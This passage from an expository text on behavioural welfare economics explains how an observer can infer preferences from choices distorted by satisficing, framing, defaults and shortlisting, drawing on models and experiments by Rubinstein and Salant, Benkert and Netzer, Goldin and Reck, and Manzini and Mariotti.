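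The chess players also differ from Rubinstein and Salant's satisficer, who always judges correctly whether an option passes. A chess player may accept a losing move and reject a winning one. An observer who assumed that every accepted move is better than every rejected one would then get some comparisons wrong. The chess data don't show which kind of recall people have. Salant and Spenkuch assume that a player who finds nothing good enough plays the last move she looked at. If she went back for the best one, her behaviour would be harder to distinguish from maximisation.

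### Does the threshold stay the same?

The welfare inference allows the threshold to change between Monday and Friday, but assumes that on any given day it is the same for every menu. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that examining another option costs k, and that the person knows the distribution from which the value z of each option comes. Caplin and colleagues show that the best policy is to stop at the first option worth more than r, where r solves

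E[max(z − r, 0)] = k.

The left-hand side is the person's expected gain from one more option when they already hold something worth r. The number of options doesn't appear in the equation, so r should be the same for short and long menus.

In an experiment by Caplin and colleagues, the threshold for simple sums rose from $9.54 with 10 options to $15.54 with 40. They suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more of a large selection helps people learn what is available.

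A threshold that depends on menu size can cause WARP violations within a single day. Suppose a, b and c are worth 8, 5 and 12, and the threshold is 7 for two options and 10 for three. The person takes a from a menu of a and c, but takes c from the full menu. No ordering explains both choices, so the observer can't construct the behavioural data set.

The threshold may also change during a search. In *Rational Choice Overload*, De Lara and Dean (2025) had 621 people choose between a default option worth 6 points and up to 20 alternatives, each written as a sum. Participants could reveal the hidden alternatives only one at a time, in a fixed order. The experimenters therefore knew how far each person had looked, whereas Caplin and colleagues could be sure only that students had looked at the options they selected.

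About half of the participants knew that all the alternatives on a menu came from either a good distribution or a bad one, but not which. When the menu contained something better than the default, they still took the default 9 percent of the time if there was one alternative, and 38 to 44 percent of the time if there were 10 or more. Most of those who did so on the longer menus had started looking but stopped too soon. People were more likely to stop the further they had got through the menu, and also if the values they had seen suggested that it came from the bad distribution. Those values mattered much less to the other participants, who knew that the values they had seen did not help predict the rest.

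People sometimes stop searching because they have become tired or discouraged, and accept something that would not have satisfied them at the start. This too can produce choices that no ordering explains. Suppose a, b and c are worth 8, 7 and 10, and a person wants at least 9 after seeing one option but will settle for 6 after seeing two. When they stop, they take the best option they have seen. Offered a and c, they look at both and take c. They also choose c over b. But offered all three, they look at a and b, stop, and take a. This is a menu effect, since c beats both a and b in pairwise choices.

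Caplin and colleagues had looked for a falling threshold and found no evidence of one. The students in their experiment knew the distribution of values, so a few poor options gave them no reason to expect less from the rest. De Lara and Dean's evidence is more relevant to an ordinary shopper, who usually doesn't know how good the rest of the selection is.

Van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, measured the threshold directly. In an online experiment, 428 people shopped for unnamed products from a series of sellers. Before the first seller, and again after each price they turned down, they reported the most they would pay, under a procedure that gave them a reason to answer truthfully. When the lowest price so far was above a person's limit, the limit rose by 35 cents for each euro of the difference. When the lowest price was below the limit,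 the limit fell by 78 cents for each euro. (The evidence that it falls more readily than it rises is weak.)

As a result, people could reject a price and later find it acceptable. In 9.7 percent of purchases, they went back to a seller they had already visited. Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that a satisficer should always choose the last option examined, unless they have examined every option. Some of van Baal's shoppers may have gone back after seeing every price, as perfect recall allows, but anyone who went back sooner was not using a fixed threshold. In 98.5 percent of cases, people bought at the lowest price they had seen, which gives some support to perfect recall over no recall where earlier offers remain open.

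### In what order do people look?

The observer also has to know the order in which the person considers the options, and a mistake about this can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the person who makes choices on Mondays and Fridays looks at c first, then a, then b. The Monday ordering, c-a-b, now matches the order of presentation, so it reveals nothing about preferences. On Fridays the person passes over c to get to a, so a must be better than c. The only possible preference ordering is then a-c-b, whereas the same choices implied c-a-b when the options came in alphabetical order. Both explanations pass the test for perfect recall, so the choices don't show in which order the person considered the options.

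Even when options are in a list, people don't always go down it in order. Caplin and colleagues classified 53 percent of the students in their main experiment as searching from the top of the screen to the bottom. These students were less likely to find the best option when it was further down. Even they seem to have skipped some of the complex sums, because in about 42 percent of cases they had selected something worth less than an option higher up the screen. In another experiment, menus contained both simple and complex sums. Of the 21 students, 14 tended to work from top to bottom, 11 tended to work from simple to complex, and eight of them did both.

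Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, used eye-tracking and found that subjects were good at choosing the best of the items they saw, but looked more often at certain parts of the display. Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris (2025), in *Pandora's rules in the laboratory*, found that search conditions had a large effect on the order in which subjects inspected the options.

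An observer who sees only the menu and the choice would have to guess the order in which the person considered the options. Eye-tracking can reveal this order, and an experimenter can impose it by uncovering one option at a time, as de Lara and Dean do. Chess players have no list to follow, and Salant and Spenkuch assume that they consider their moves in random order. That assumption is enough to test for satisficing when the value of every move is already known. But Rubinstein and Salant's observer is trying to infer what the options are worth to the person, which requires knowing which options the person passed over.

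## When the observer knows the frame

An observer who knows which circumstance produced each displayed ordering, and has a theory of how circumstances affect people, can often infer more about a person's preferences than one who sees only the orderings. This observer may also be able to work out which circumstances would help the person choose well.

### Choosing from a menu in a frame

Salant and Rubinstein describe choices in known frames with an extended choice function, which gives the alternative c(A, f) that the person picks from each menu A in each frame f. The frame might be the order of a list, a deadline, or the default (the option the person gets by doing nothing).

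In one of their examples, the frame is the number of options, n, that a person has time to consider. Options always come to her mind in the same order, and she picks the one she likes best from the first n. Suppose she is choosing between tea and coffee, and takes tea when she has time to consider only one of them but coffee when she can consider both. An observer who knows n can tell that tea comes to mind first and that she prefers coffee. Without knowing n, the observer sees only that she sometimes takes tea and sometimes coffee, which is also what someone who thinks of coffee first but prefers tea would do.

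Rubinstein and Salant use the term "extended behavioural data set" for a set of pairs (≻<sub>f</sub>, f), each consisting of an ordering and the frame in which it was displayed. The distortion function now also depends on the frame, so D(≻, f) is the set of orderings that someone with welfare ordering ≻ might display in frame f. A welfare ordering ≻ is a candidate if ≻<sub>f</sub> belongs to D(≻, f) for every pair in the data.

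Knowing the frame behind each observation can rule out candidates but never add any, because the observer has to allow only for what the person might display in that frame, rather than in any frame. Seeing the same ordering again can also be informative now, since it may rule out different candidates in different frames.

### Highlighted options

A shop can highlight products by placing them near the till, and a website can do so by showing them in a special colour. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that a shopper adds a bonus of zero or more to the value of each highlighted product. The frame f is the set of highlighted products. The bonuses can move these products up past others and change their order among themselves, but the rest stay in their true order. So D<sub>H</sub>(≻, f) contains every ordering in which only highlighted products rank above products the shopper truly prefers to them.

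If the shopper ranks a above b when a is not highlighted, the observer can infer that a is better, written a ≻<sub>H</sub> b, because only highlighting can lift a product above a better one. The candidates for her true preference are all the orderings that agree with these inferred comparisons. A candidate can reverse her ranking of two products only if the one she ranked higher was highlighted.

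Suppose that fruit is worth 10 to a shopper, nuts 7 and chocolate 5, and that she adds 4 to whatever is by the till. The observer knows which product is by the till each week, but not the values or the size of the bonus:

| By the till | Values with the bonus | Displayed ordering | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | fruit 10, chocolate 9, nuts 7 | fruit-chocolate-nuts | fruit is better than chocolate and nuts |
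| Nuts | nuts 11, fruit 10, chocolate 5 | nuts-fruit-chocolate | fruit is better than chocolate |
| Fruit | fruit 14, nuts 7, chocolate 5 | fruit-nuts-chocolate | nuts are better than chocolate |

The only ranking that fits is fruit-nuts-chocolate. If the observer had no idea what was by the till, all three products might have been there every week, and any ranking would fit. Even an observer who knew that the grocer promoted exactly one product each week, but not which, couldn't rule out fruit-chocolate-nuts.

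The data can also refute the model. If the shopper ranked nuts above fruit in a week when only chocolate was by the till, the observer would infer that nuts are better than fruit, which contradicts what happened in the first week.

All of this assumes that highlighting never makes a product less attractive. A shopper who suspects that grocers promote what they can't sell might think less of a product because it is by the till. The observer would then wrongly conclude that whatever she ranked above it was better.

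### Advertising

Some distortions depend on how much better one option is than another, so an ordering alone can't describe them. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a person influenced by advertising. Each product x has a positive value u(x) to her, and she sees i(x) advertisements for it. She ranks products by i(x)u(x) instead of u(x).

The frame is now i, the number of advertisements for each product. Whenever the person displays x above y in frame i, the observer writes down the inequality i(x)u(x) > i(y)u(y). A ranking is a candidate if one set of values u, the same in every frame, produces it and satisfies all the inequalities.

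Suppose the person ranks three products in two different months:

| Month | Advertisements for a, b and c | Displayed ordering | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1, 3 and 4 | c-a-b | 4u(c) > u(a) > 3u(b) |
| April | 3, 2 and 1 | a-b-c | 3u(a) > 2u(b) > u(c) |

Comparing a and c directly doesn't help, because in each month the person ranked whichever was more heavily advertised above the other. Both can be compared with b instead. In March, a beat b with a third of b's advertising, so a is worth more than three times as much as b. In April, c had half of b's advertising and lost to b, so c is worth less than twice as much as b. Therefore a must be better than c.

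The observer can't tell whether b or c is better. Values of 8, 2 and 3 for a, b and c satisfy every inequality and give the ranking a-c-b, but values of 3.2, 1 and 0.9 also satisfy them and give a-b-c. A month with equal advertising for b and c would show which ranking is correct. If the person ever ranked b above a when b had only twice as much advertising as a, no values would satisfy all the inequalities, and the observer would have to reject the model.

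Choices alone would be useless here because, as Salant and Rubinstein point out, enough advertising can make the person pick any option from any menu. Knowing the number of advertisements helps, but only if the observer also has the right formula for their effect. For example, if the third advertisement has less effect than the first, the observer will overestimate how much better a is than b.

### Choosing a frame for someone else

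Governments and employers sometimes present options in a way meant to help people choose better, without removing any. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a nudge. Whether a nudge helps depends on what people really prefer. Benkert and Netzer ask when an observer could learn enough about those preferences from choices in different frames to tell whether it does.

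Benkert and Netzer assume that the observer knows the decision process, that each welfare ordering leads to exactly one displayed ordering in each frame, and that for every welfare ordering at least one frame causes no mistakes. The observer works out the candidate welfare orderings and then compares frames. One frame is at least as good as a second if, according to every candidate, the person's choice from every menu is at least as good in the first frame as in the second. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every candidate, the first frame reverses no pair of alternatives that the second leaves in the right order.

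In one example, a search engine shows two of four products on its first page and the other two on its second. Some products may be out of stock. The shopper picks the best available product on the first page, and looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available. Her true ranking is c-a-b-d.

When a and b are on the first page, she displays the ordering a-b-c-d. The observer infers that a is better than b and that c is better than d, because she compares products on the same page correctly. Six welfare orderings remain. The observer then puts a and d on the first page, and she displays a-d-c-b. This shows that a is also better than d, and that c is better than b. Four orderings remain, all with a and c in the top two places. The best frame therefore puts a and c on the first page, even though the observer still doesn't know which of them she likes more.

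Now suppose the shopper is a satisficer with the same true ranking, who always finds only her best two products, a and c, good enough. She takes whichever of them comes first in a list. The observer can again learn that a and c are her best two products, but no list will show which one she prefers, because her choice between them depends only on their order. The observer therefore doesn't know which to list first so that she ends up with the better one. The searcher doesn't need this help, because she compares a and c herself once they are on the same page.

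Benkert and Netzer show in general that an observer can find a best frame only if the person's choices in all the frames together would reveal her welfare ordering. Suppose that two different orderings lead to the same behaviour in every frame. Each ordering has some frame that causes no mistakes, so a best frame would have to cause none under either ordering. But then her choices in that frame would follow her true ordering, so they would differ between the two orderings, which contradicts the assumption.

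Sometimes the observer can't even rule out a bad frame. This happens when applying a second frame to an ordering already distorted by a first gives the same result as applying the second frame alone. The ordering a person displays in any frame could then be her true one, in which case that frame causes no mistakes. Benkert and Netzer show that satisficing has this property, with or without recall, as long as the number of satisfactory options is fixed. (Rubinstein and Salant's observer could learn which option was best because the threshold sometimes rose until only one option passed.) The property also holds for a person who always chooses the default from two options.

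### How much data it takes

Even when the choices would eventually reveal the best frame, the observer may need to see many choices first. Benkert and Netzer count how many frames the observer must try to be sure of finding the best one, whatever the person's preferences. For the search engine with at least three products, the observer needs two or three frames. Three are needed only if the first page holds exactly half the products and that number is odd.

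Other processes can require many more trials. With m alternatives there are m! possible welfare orderings, and the observer can always arrange the trials so that each trial rules out at least one ordering. So m! − 1 trials are always enough, but for some processes the observer may need all of them. This limit is 23 trials for four alternatives and 3,628,799 for ten. Each trial also requires choices from enough menus to reveal an ordering.

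These figures assume that the observer can see and control the whole frame. If a satisficer's threshold changes from day to day, the observer may know the order of the list but not the threshold. One welfare ordering might then produce all the behaviour that another would, plus some extra behaviour on certain days. If the extra behaviour hasn't appeared, the observer can't tell whether it never will or just hasn't yet.

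### People who choose against the frame

An observer often sees each person choose only once, in one frame. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) shows what the observer can learn by comparing groups of people instead. Their method doesn't require a full model of the decision process.

They give an example in which an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. If the default is to refuse, 40 percent give permission, and if the default is to allow it, 65 percent do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

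- The default doesn't change what a customer prefers.
- Customers who face one default are similar to those who face the other.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- A default never pushes anyone away from the default option.

Under these assumptions, the 40 percent who give permission when they have to opt in would give it under either default, and the 35 percent who refuse when they have to opt out would refuse under either. So 75 percent of customers choose consistently, and 40/75 of them, or about 53 percent, prefer to give permission. As with the highlighted products, choices that go against the frame are the informative ones.

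The other 25 percent follow the default, so the observer can't infer their preferences from their choices. The share of all customers who prefer to give permission is therefore between 40 percent, if all of these people would rather refuse, and 65 percent, if none would. To narrow this range, the observer has to assume something about how people who follow defaults compare with those who don't. The simplest assumption is that both groups have the same preferences.

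One way to check is to make the default easier to resist, for instance by simplifying the form. Suppose that after this change 45 percent give permission under one default and 50 percent under the other. Now 95 percent choose consistently, 20 points more than before, but the share who consistently give permission has risen by only 5 points. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to give permission, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent all along. This holds only if the simpler form doesn't change anyone's preferences or make anyone more likely to follow the default.

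Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Before the change, 49.1 percent of new employees joined. Afterwards, 85.9 percent did. This implies that 63.2 percent of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7 percent of those prefer to join. What the observer concludes about the rest depends on the assumption:

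| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because too little is at stake to justify the effort of deciding | 56% | 69% |

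The data cast doubt on the assumption that both groups have the same preferences. The types of employees who were more consistent, such as the better paid, were also more likely to prefer joining. Matching employees by pay and other characteristics accounts for some of this, but employees who match on all of them may still differ in how much they stand to gain from the plan. The estimate based on effort is meant to capture that difference, but it requires assuming a particular decision process.

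People may also make the same mistake under both defaults. An employee who gives too little weight to the future might stay out of the plan either way, and Goldin and Reck's method would treat staying out as her preference. They found some reassuring evidence that in groups where fewer people preferred to join, fewer were still at the firm after two years, when the employer's contributions become the employee's own. Many of those who stayed out may have expected to leave before then.

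Benkert and Netzer's result about defaults still holds. If a particular employee joins under automatic enrolment, Goldin and Reck can't tell whether she wanted to. They can estimate how many employees want to join because some people resist the default, and Goldin and Reck assume that those people's preferences are informative about everyone else's.

### What a planner would need to know

Even a good estimate of how many people prefer each option isn't enough to determine which frame is best for them as a group. Suppose 60 percent of the people who follow a default would gain $100 from joining a plan, while the other 40 percent would lose $200. Automatic enrolment would then benefit most of them but leave the group worse off by an average of $20 per person.

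Manski and Sheshinski (2024), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, make this point about paternalistic policies generally. They consider a planner who wants to maximise total welfare. For people with a given utility function u, the average loss from a policy s is

Σ<sub>i</sub> [u* − u(i)] × P(i | u, s),

where u* is the utility of their best option, u(i) is the utility of option i, and P(i | u, s) is the probability that they choose i under the policy. The planner then averages this over everyone. This requires knowing how many people have each utility function and how likely they are to make each mistake, and Manski and Sheshinski argue that planners rarely know either. In a simple example of theirs, even the ranking of different sets of permitted options switches back and forth as people become more rational.

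People can show a large framing effect without making harmful mistakes. Manski and Sheshinski discuss an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. When the experimenters described the results as lives saved, 72 percent of subjects chose the certain outcome. When they described the same results as deaths, 22 percent did. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors loses nothing by switching between them.

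Conversely, a nudge can change behaviour in the intended direction and still do harm. In *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) found that labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks and of cars with low fuel economy, but may have lowered welfare because they made people's mistakes vary more in size.

Manski and Sheshinski's argument has less force against Benkert and Netzer's way of comparing frames, and it is not an objection to inferring one person's ranking. If one frame is at least as good as another for every candidate and every menu, the observer doesn't need to know how strongly the person prefers one option to another. In the search example, the observer could put a and c on the first page without knowing how much better they were than b and d. The argument matters much more when one frame has to serve many people who want different things, as at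 the pension firm.

Manski and Sheshinski also hold that the mental process behind people's mistakes doesn't matter for welfare once the planner knows their preferences and the probability of each choice. But a planner who has to infer preferences from choices needs some theory of the mistakes. Goldin and Reck's four assumptions are a modest theory of this kind, and even they don't determine what people who follow the default want.

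Manski and Sheshinski suggest that planners who lack the necessary knowledge should use a rule designed for uncertainty. One such rule is minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one. Suppose everyone at the pension firm who follows the default has the same amount at stake. Under the four assumptions alone, any share of them might want to join, so either default could be wrong for all of them and the rule ranks the two equally. If the planner accepts that the share is between 56 and 71 percent, automatic enrolment is better. But it could still be the worse default if those who would rather not join, perhaps because they are short of cash, have more to lose than the others have to gain.

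## Shortlisting and categorising before choosing

Rubinstein and Salant's framework can't handle choices that conflict when only the menu changes, such as the driver's pairwise cycle. Manzini and Mariotti proposed two procedures that could lead to such choices. In both, the person first drops some alternatives from the menu and then picks the best of the rest.

In the rational shortlist method (2007), the person drops single alternatives that compare badly with others on the menu, whereas in Manzini and Mariotti's "categorize then choose" (final version 2012), the person drops whole groups. The observer can infer much more about welfare from the later model, but only by assuming that people don't simplify when they have just two options.

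### The rational shortlist method

An arbitrator has to pick one of three settlements, a, b or c. He first drops any settlement if another one on the menu is better for someone and worse for nobody. He then picks the fairest of those left. Suppose that c is better than a for someone and worse for nobody, and that no other pair compares in this way. In order of fairness, the settlements rank a, b, c. Manzini and Mariotti use this example to show how a sensible procedure can lead to a cycle:

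| Menu | Shortlist | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b | a |
| b, c | b, c | b |
| a, c | c | c |
| a, b, c | b, c | b |

The arbitrator picks a over b, b over c, and c over a.

In general, the person has two criteria, P₁ and P₂. Each is an asymmetric relation, which means that if it ranks x above y, it doesn't also rank y above x. It may leave some pairs unranked, and it need not be transitive. If max(S; P) stands for the alternatives in S that no other member of S beats under P, the choice from menu S is the single alternative in

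max(max(S; P₁); P₂).

The person applies the same criteria in the same order to every menu. If the first criterion always leaves just one alternative, the second never matters and the person is an ordinary maximiser.

The method can't produce a menu effect. Suppose x wins every pairwise choice in a menu. For each rival y, the first criterion that ranks x and y must put x higher, because otherwise the person would have picked y from the pair. So no rival can remove x, and x removes every rival that something else hasn't already removed. The person therefore picks x from the whole menu. The same argument works for any number of criteria.

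This limits how well the method can explain the camera experiment, in which adding the inferior camera C drew people to B. If someone would choose A over B but chooses B when C is also available, the rational shortlist method implies that C eliminated A from the shortlist. This person would then also have to choose C over A when offered only those two, which seems unlikely because so few people chose C.

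### Testing for a shortlist

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices from all menus fit the rational shortlist method if and only if they satisfy two conditions.

- **Weak WARP:** if the person picks x over y from the pair, and also picks x from a large menu that contains y, the person doesn't pick y from any menu in between that contains x. For example, someone who picks steak over fish, and still picks steak when the menu also has a large selection of pizzas, doesn't pick fish when it has a small selection of pizzas.
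- **Expansion:** if the person picks x from each of two menus, the person also picks x when we merge them.

A shortlister's choices must satisfy Weak WARP. Suppose someone chooses x over y when only those two are available, and also chooses x from a large menu that includes y. Under Weak WARP, that person never chooses y from a smaller menu, drawn from the large one, that includes x. Shortlisting guarantees this because nothing on the large menu beats x under the first criterion, so x makes the shortlist on the smaller menu too. x also beats y under one of the two criteria, because it was chosen when only those two were available, so the person can't end up with y.

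They must satisfy Expansion for a similar reason. If the person picks x from both menus, nothing on either menu beats x under the first criterion, so x makes the shortlist on the merged menu. Anything else on that shortlist would also have made the shortlist on the menu it came from, where it had fewer rivals. It didn't beat x there under the second criterion, so it doesn't now. (With three or more criteria this argument breaks down, and Expansion can fail.)

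To prove the converse, Manzini and Mariotti construct two criteria from the person's choices. The first ranks x above y if the person never picks y when x is available. The second ranks x above y if the person picks x when only x and y are available. If the person picks x from a menu, the first criterion can't remove x, because everything else on that menu was available when the person picked it. The second can remove x only if the first has left some z that the person picks over x when only those two are available.

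Suppose the first criterion failed to remove such a z. Then for each other alternative on the menu, the person picks z from some menu that includes it. By Expansion, the person also picks z from the menu formed by merging all these menus. So the person picks z over x from the pair and z from the merged menu, but x from the original menu, which contains the pair and is contained in the merged menu. Weak WARP rules this out, so the first criterion must remove every such z.

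### What the shortlist reveals

The two constructed criteria explain the choices, but the person may have used different ones. In the arbitrator's case, the constructed first criterion ranks b above c, but he actually made that comparison on grounds of fairness. Manzini and Mariotti (2005) point out in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* that the ordinary model of choice doesn't have this problem, because only one preference can explain consistent choices from every menu.

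Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, identify which rankings the observer can infer with certainty. The first criterion must rank x above y if the person picks y from some menu but switches to a third alternative when we add x. The person passed over the third alternative when y was on the shortlist, so y must no longer be on it, and only x could have removed it. The second criterion must rank x above y if the person picks x from a menu containing both, but picks y after we add more alternatives. The later choice of y shows that the first criterion doesn't rank x above y, and Weak WARP implies that the person would pick x from the pair.

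The arbitrator chooses a when only a and b are available, but switches to b when c is also available. The observer can infer that c beats a under the first criterion and that a beats b under the second. Either criterion could explain the choice of b over c.

The observer also has to decide which criterion reflects welfare. Dutta and Horan describe a shopper who considers only the products that win a competition for her attention and then takes the one she likes best, so her second criterion is her preference. They also describe people who must choose one product in a survey even when they have no preference between some of them. Their first criterion is their preference, and the second only breaks ties. The driver's choices show that route B beats C under the first criterion and that C beats A under the second. The observer should therefore conclude that B is better than C if the first criterion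 is the driver's preference, or that C is better than A if the second is.

If someone's choices obey WARP, the first criterion could account for all of them, and the second could be any ordering. An observer therefore learns nothing about the second-stage preference unless the person chooses irrationally. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, find this paradoxical because the model is meant to generalise rational choice. They show that several other two-stage models have the same feature.

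### Categorize then choose

A visitor to a new town gets a long list of restaurants from her hotel. She sorts them by cuisine, decides on Italian, and picks the Italian restaurant she thinks is best. But if her only options were that restaurant and a particular Mexican one, she might well choose the Mexican one. Manzini and Mariotti use this example to introduce a procedure in which people cope with long menus by ignoring whole categories.

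A category is a set of alternatives. Categories can overlap, since a person might sort products both by price and by brand. The person ranks some categories above others, subject to two conditions:

1. If one category ranks above another, they have no members in common.
2. They don't both consist of a single alternative, so between them they have at least three members.

The person first drops every alternative in a category that ranks below another category, provided that all members of both categories are on the menu. She then picks the remaining alternative that she prefers to each of the others. Her preference ranks every pair of alternatives but need not be transitive.

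Suppose the list has two Italian restaurants and one Mexican. The visitor likes the Mexican best, but she ranks the category of the two Italians above the category containing only the Mexican. From the full list, she drops the Mexican and goes to the better Italian. If one Italian is closed, the comparison between categories no longer applies, and she goes to the Mexican. This procedure can therefore produce a menu effect, because she chooses her favourite over either Italian alone but not when all three are available.

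Manzini and Mariotti give an example with four alternatives, w, x, y and z. When choosing between two alternatives, the person picks x over each of the others, and y over w and z. The person ranks the category {y} above the category {x, w}, and makes no other comparisons between categories.

| Menu | Dropped | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair that includes x | nothing | x |
| x, y, z | nothing | x |
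| x, w, z | nothing | x |
| y, w, z | nothing | y |
| x, y, w | x and w | y |
| x, y, w, z | x and w | y |

The person might be looking for a mortgage. If x and w both have variable rates, seeing them together may lead the person to group them as "the variable-rate ones" and dismiss both. When x is on offer without w, the person considers it on its merits.

The procedure can also produce cycles. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over w, and w over x, and ranks {x, y} above {w}. When all three are available, the person drops w and then picks x over y.

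### Why pairs reveal the preference

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit categorize then choose if and only if they satisfy Weak WARP. Rational shortlist methods must satisfy both Weak WARP and Expansion, so they all fit categorize then choose too. Manzini and Mariotti also prove that only one preference can explain the choices.

The preference is unique because of the second condition on categories. A comparison between categories applies only when all their members are on the menu, and the categories compared always have at least three members between them. A menu of two can't contain them all, so the person never drops anything from a pair and always picks the option they prefer.

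The choices must satisfy Weak WARP. Suppose the person picks x over y from the pair, but picks y from a larger menu that contains x. The person prefers x, so they must have dropped it because of two categories on the larger menu. Any menu that contains all of that menu's options also contains those two categories, so the person drops x there too and can't choose it.

For the other direction, Manzini and Mariotti again construct an explanation from the choices. For each menu, they put the person's choice and everything it beats in pairwise choices in one category, and everything that beats it in a second, lower-ranked category. This eliminates every alternative the person prefers to the one chosen. A comparison constructed for one menu could still eliminate the alternative the person chooses from a larger menu, but only if that alternative also beat the smaller menu's choice in a pair, which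 Weak WARP excludes.

Different categories can produce the same choices. In the example with four alternatives, ranking {y, w} above {x} leads to exactly the same choices as ranking {y} above {x, w}. The observer can't tell whether the person dismissed w along with x, or dismissed x because y and w were both there. This doesn't matter for judging welfare, since both explanations imply the same preference.

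Weak WARP excludes some behaviour that seems quite possible. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) points out that neither of Manzini and Mariotti's procedures can explain why someone would switch from x to y and then back to x as the menu changes. In the camera example, a shopper who prefers A might switch to B after seeing a camera clearly worse than B. If the shop then adds one clearly worse than A, she might switch back.

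### A complete welfare ordering

If a person's choices satisfy Weak WARP and their choices from pairs contain no cycle, the preference is transitive as well as complete. Manzini and Mariotti call this the transitive version of the model and propose using the preference as the person's welfare ordering.

The observer can read this ordering directly from the choices between pairs, which takes 45 choices for ten alternatives. Choices from larger menus only test the model and don't change the ranking, however often they conflict with it. In the four-alternative example, the observer concludes that x is best for the person, even though they never pick it from the full menu. Manzini and Mariotti argue that when a choice from a larger menu reverses a choice from a pair, the reversal reflects how the person copes with complexity, and the observer should ignore it when judging welfare.

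Here the observer always ends up with exactly one candidate, which is a stronger conclusion than the earlier models allow. In those models, small errors or satisficing can leave the observer unable to compare some alternatives even after seeing many choices.

The transitive version can't recover any of the driver's preferences, though, because no ordering fits a pairwise cycle. The rational shortlist method recovers one comparison. The two models overlap only in ordinary rational choice, since the rational shortlist method can explain only violations of WARP that involve cycles, and the transitive version only those that don't.

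With three alternatives, categorize then choose can explain all 24 choice functions, because there is no menu in between a pair and the full menu for Weak WARP to restrict. An observer needs at least four alternatives to test it. There are then 20,736 choice functions, and a count of those that satisfy each set of conditions shows how much the models differ:

| Model | Choice functions it can explain | Share of all |
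|---|---|---|
| A single ordering | 24 | 0.1% |
| Rational shortlist method | 264 | 1.3% |
| Categorize then choose, transitive version | 3,168 | 15.3% |
| Categorize then choose | 7,296 | 35.2% |

Someone who chose at random would therefore satisfy Weak WARP about a third of the time. Most subjects in Manzini and Mariotti's experiment satisfied it, which is better than chance but not strong evidence by itself that they were using categories.

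### Adding and removing options

Under categorize then choose, adding an option worse than the current choice or removing an unchosen option can change what a person picks, which wouldn't happen if the person had a single preference ordering. Manzini and Mariotti show that adding the worse option can't make the person better off, and removing the unchosen option can't make the person worse off.

In the four-alternative example, the person picks x from x, y and z. Adding w, which is worse than x, makes the person switch to y, which is also worse than x. When all four are available, removing w makes the person better off, because they switch from y to x, but removing z doesn't change their choice of y.

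Both results follow from Weak WARP. Suppose that removing an unchosen option makes the person switch from x to something worse, y. Then the person picks x over y from the pair and x from the large menu, but y from the menu in between, which Weak WARP rules out. Now suppose the person picks x and we add an option worse than x. If the person picks the new option, they end up with something worse. If they switch to an old option that is better than x, they pick that option from the pair and from the new menu, but x from the old menu, which again violates Weak WARP.

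Marketers could use the first result to steer customers towards a worse product by adding options to the list. The second is useful to anyone designing a menu for someone else's benefit. The planners in the previous section needed to know a good deal about people's preferences and mistakes, but here an employer could remove any pension fund an employee wasn't going to choose and leave her at least as well off, whatever her preferences. The employer would have to remove the funds one at a time and check her choice after each, because she might switch to a fund it planned to remove next. This is harder with many employees, because a fund that one of them never picks may be another's favourite.

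The results don't cover every change to a menu. Adding a better option can do harm. Suppose the visitor is choosing between a Mexican restaurant and an Italian one, and prefers the Mexican. If an even better Mexican restaurant opens, she may start to group the two Mexican restaurants together, dismiss both, and go to the Italian. Removing the option a person currently picks doesn't always do harm, either. With two Italians and her favourite Mexican on the list, the visitor picks the better Italian. If that restaurant closes, she goes to the Mexican, which she prefers.

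### Can the observer trust choices from pairs?

All these conclusions about welfare assume that people don't simplify when choosing between two options. Manzini and Mariotti build this assumption into their definition of a category, and choices alone can barely test it, because the model treats whichever option a person picks from a pair as the one they prefer. Only a cycle in these pairwise choices would count against the version that assumes transitive preferences.

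Freer and Nosratabadi's results show how much an assumption of this kind contributes. They used an experiment in which 113 Japanese students each chose from the same 20 menus, six of which were pairs. The menus were drawn from ten plans that each paid 2,400 yen in three instalments. For the students whose choices fitted an ordinary preference, they could infer 63 percent of the 45 comparisons between plans. Under the rational shortlist method and three similar models, they could infer at most 2 percent, which is less than one comparison per student.

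They then added the assumption that at least two options always survive the first stage, so people choosing from a pair compare both options. The share of comparisons they could infer rose tenfold, to about 20 percent. It rose by about as much with this assumption alone, after they dropped every other restriction on the first stage, so nearly all the information about welfare came from the added assumption. Adding it hardly changed the number of students whose choices fitted each model.

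The premise is most plausible when the menu's length causes the difficulty. The visitor groups restaurants by cuisine because there are too many to consider individually, and with only two she doesn't need to. *Attention Overload* (2021) similarly suggests that people will be more attentive to pairs because fewer options compete for their attention. The experiment by de Lara and Dean supports this. One group wrongly kept the default far less often with one alternative than with ten or more, so choices from pairs were much more reliable, though not free of mistakes.

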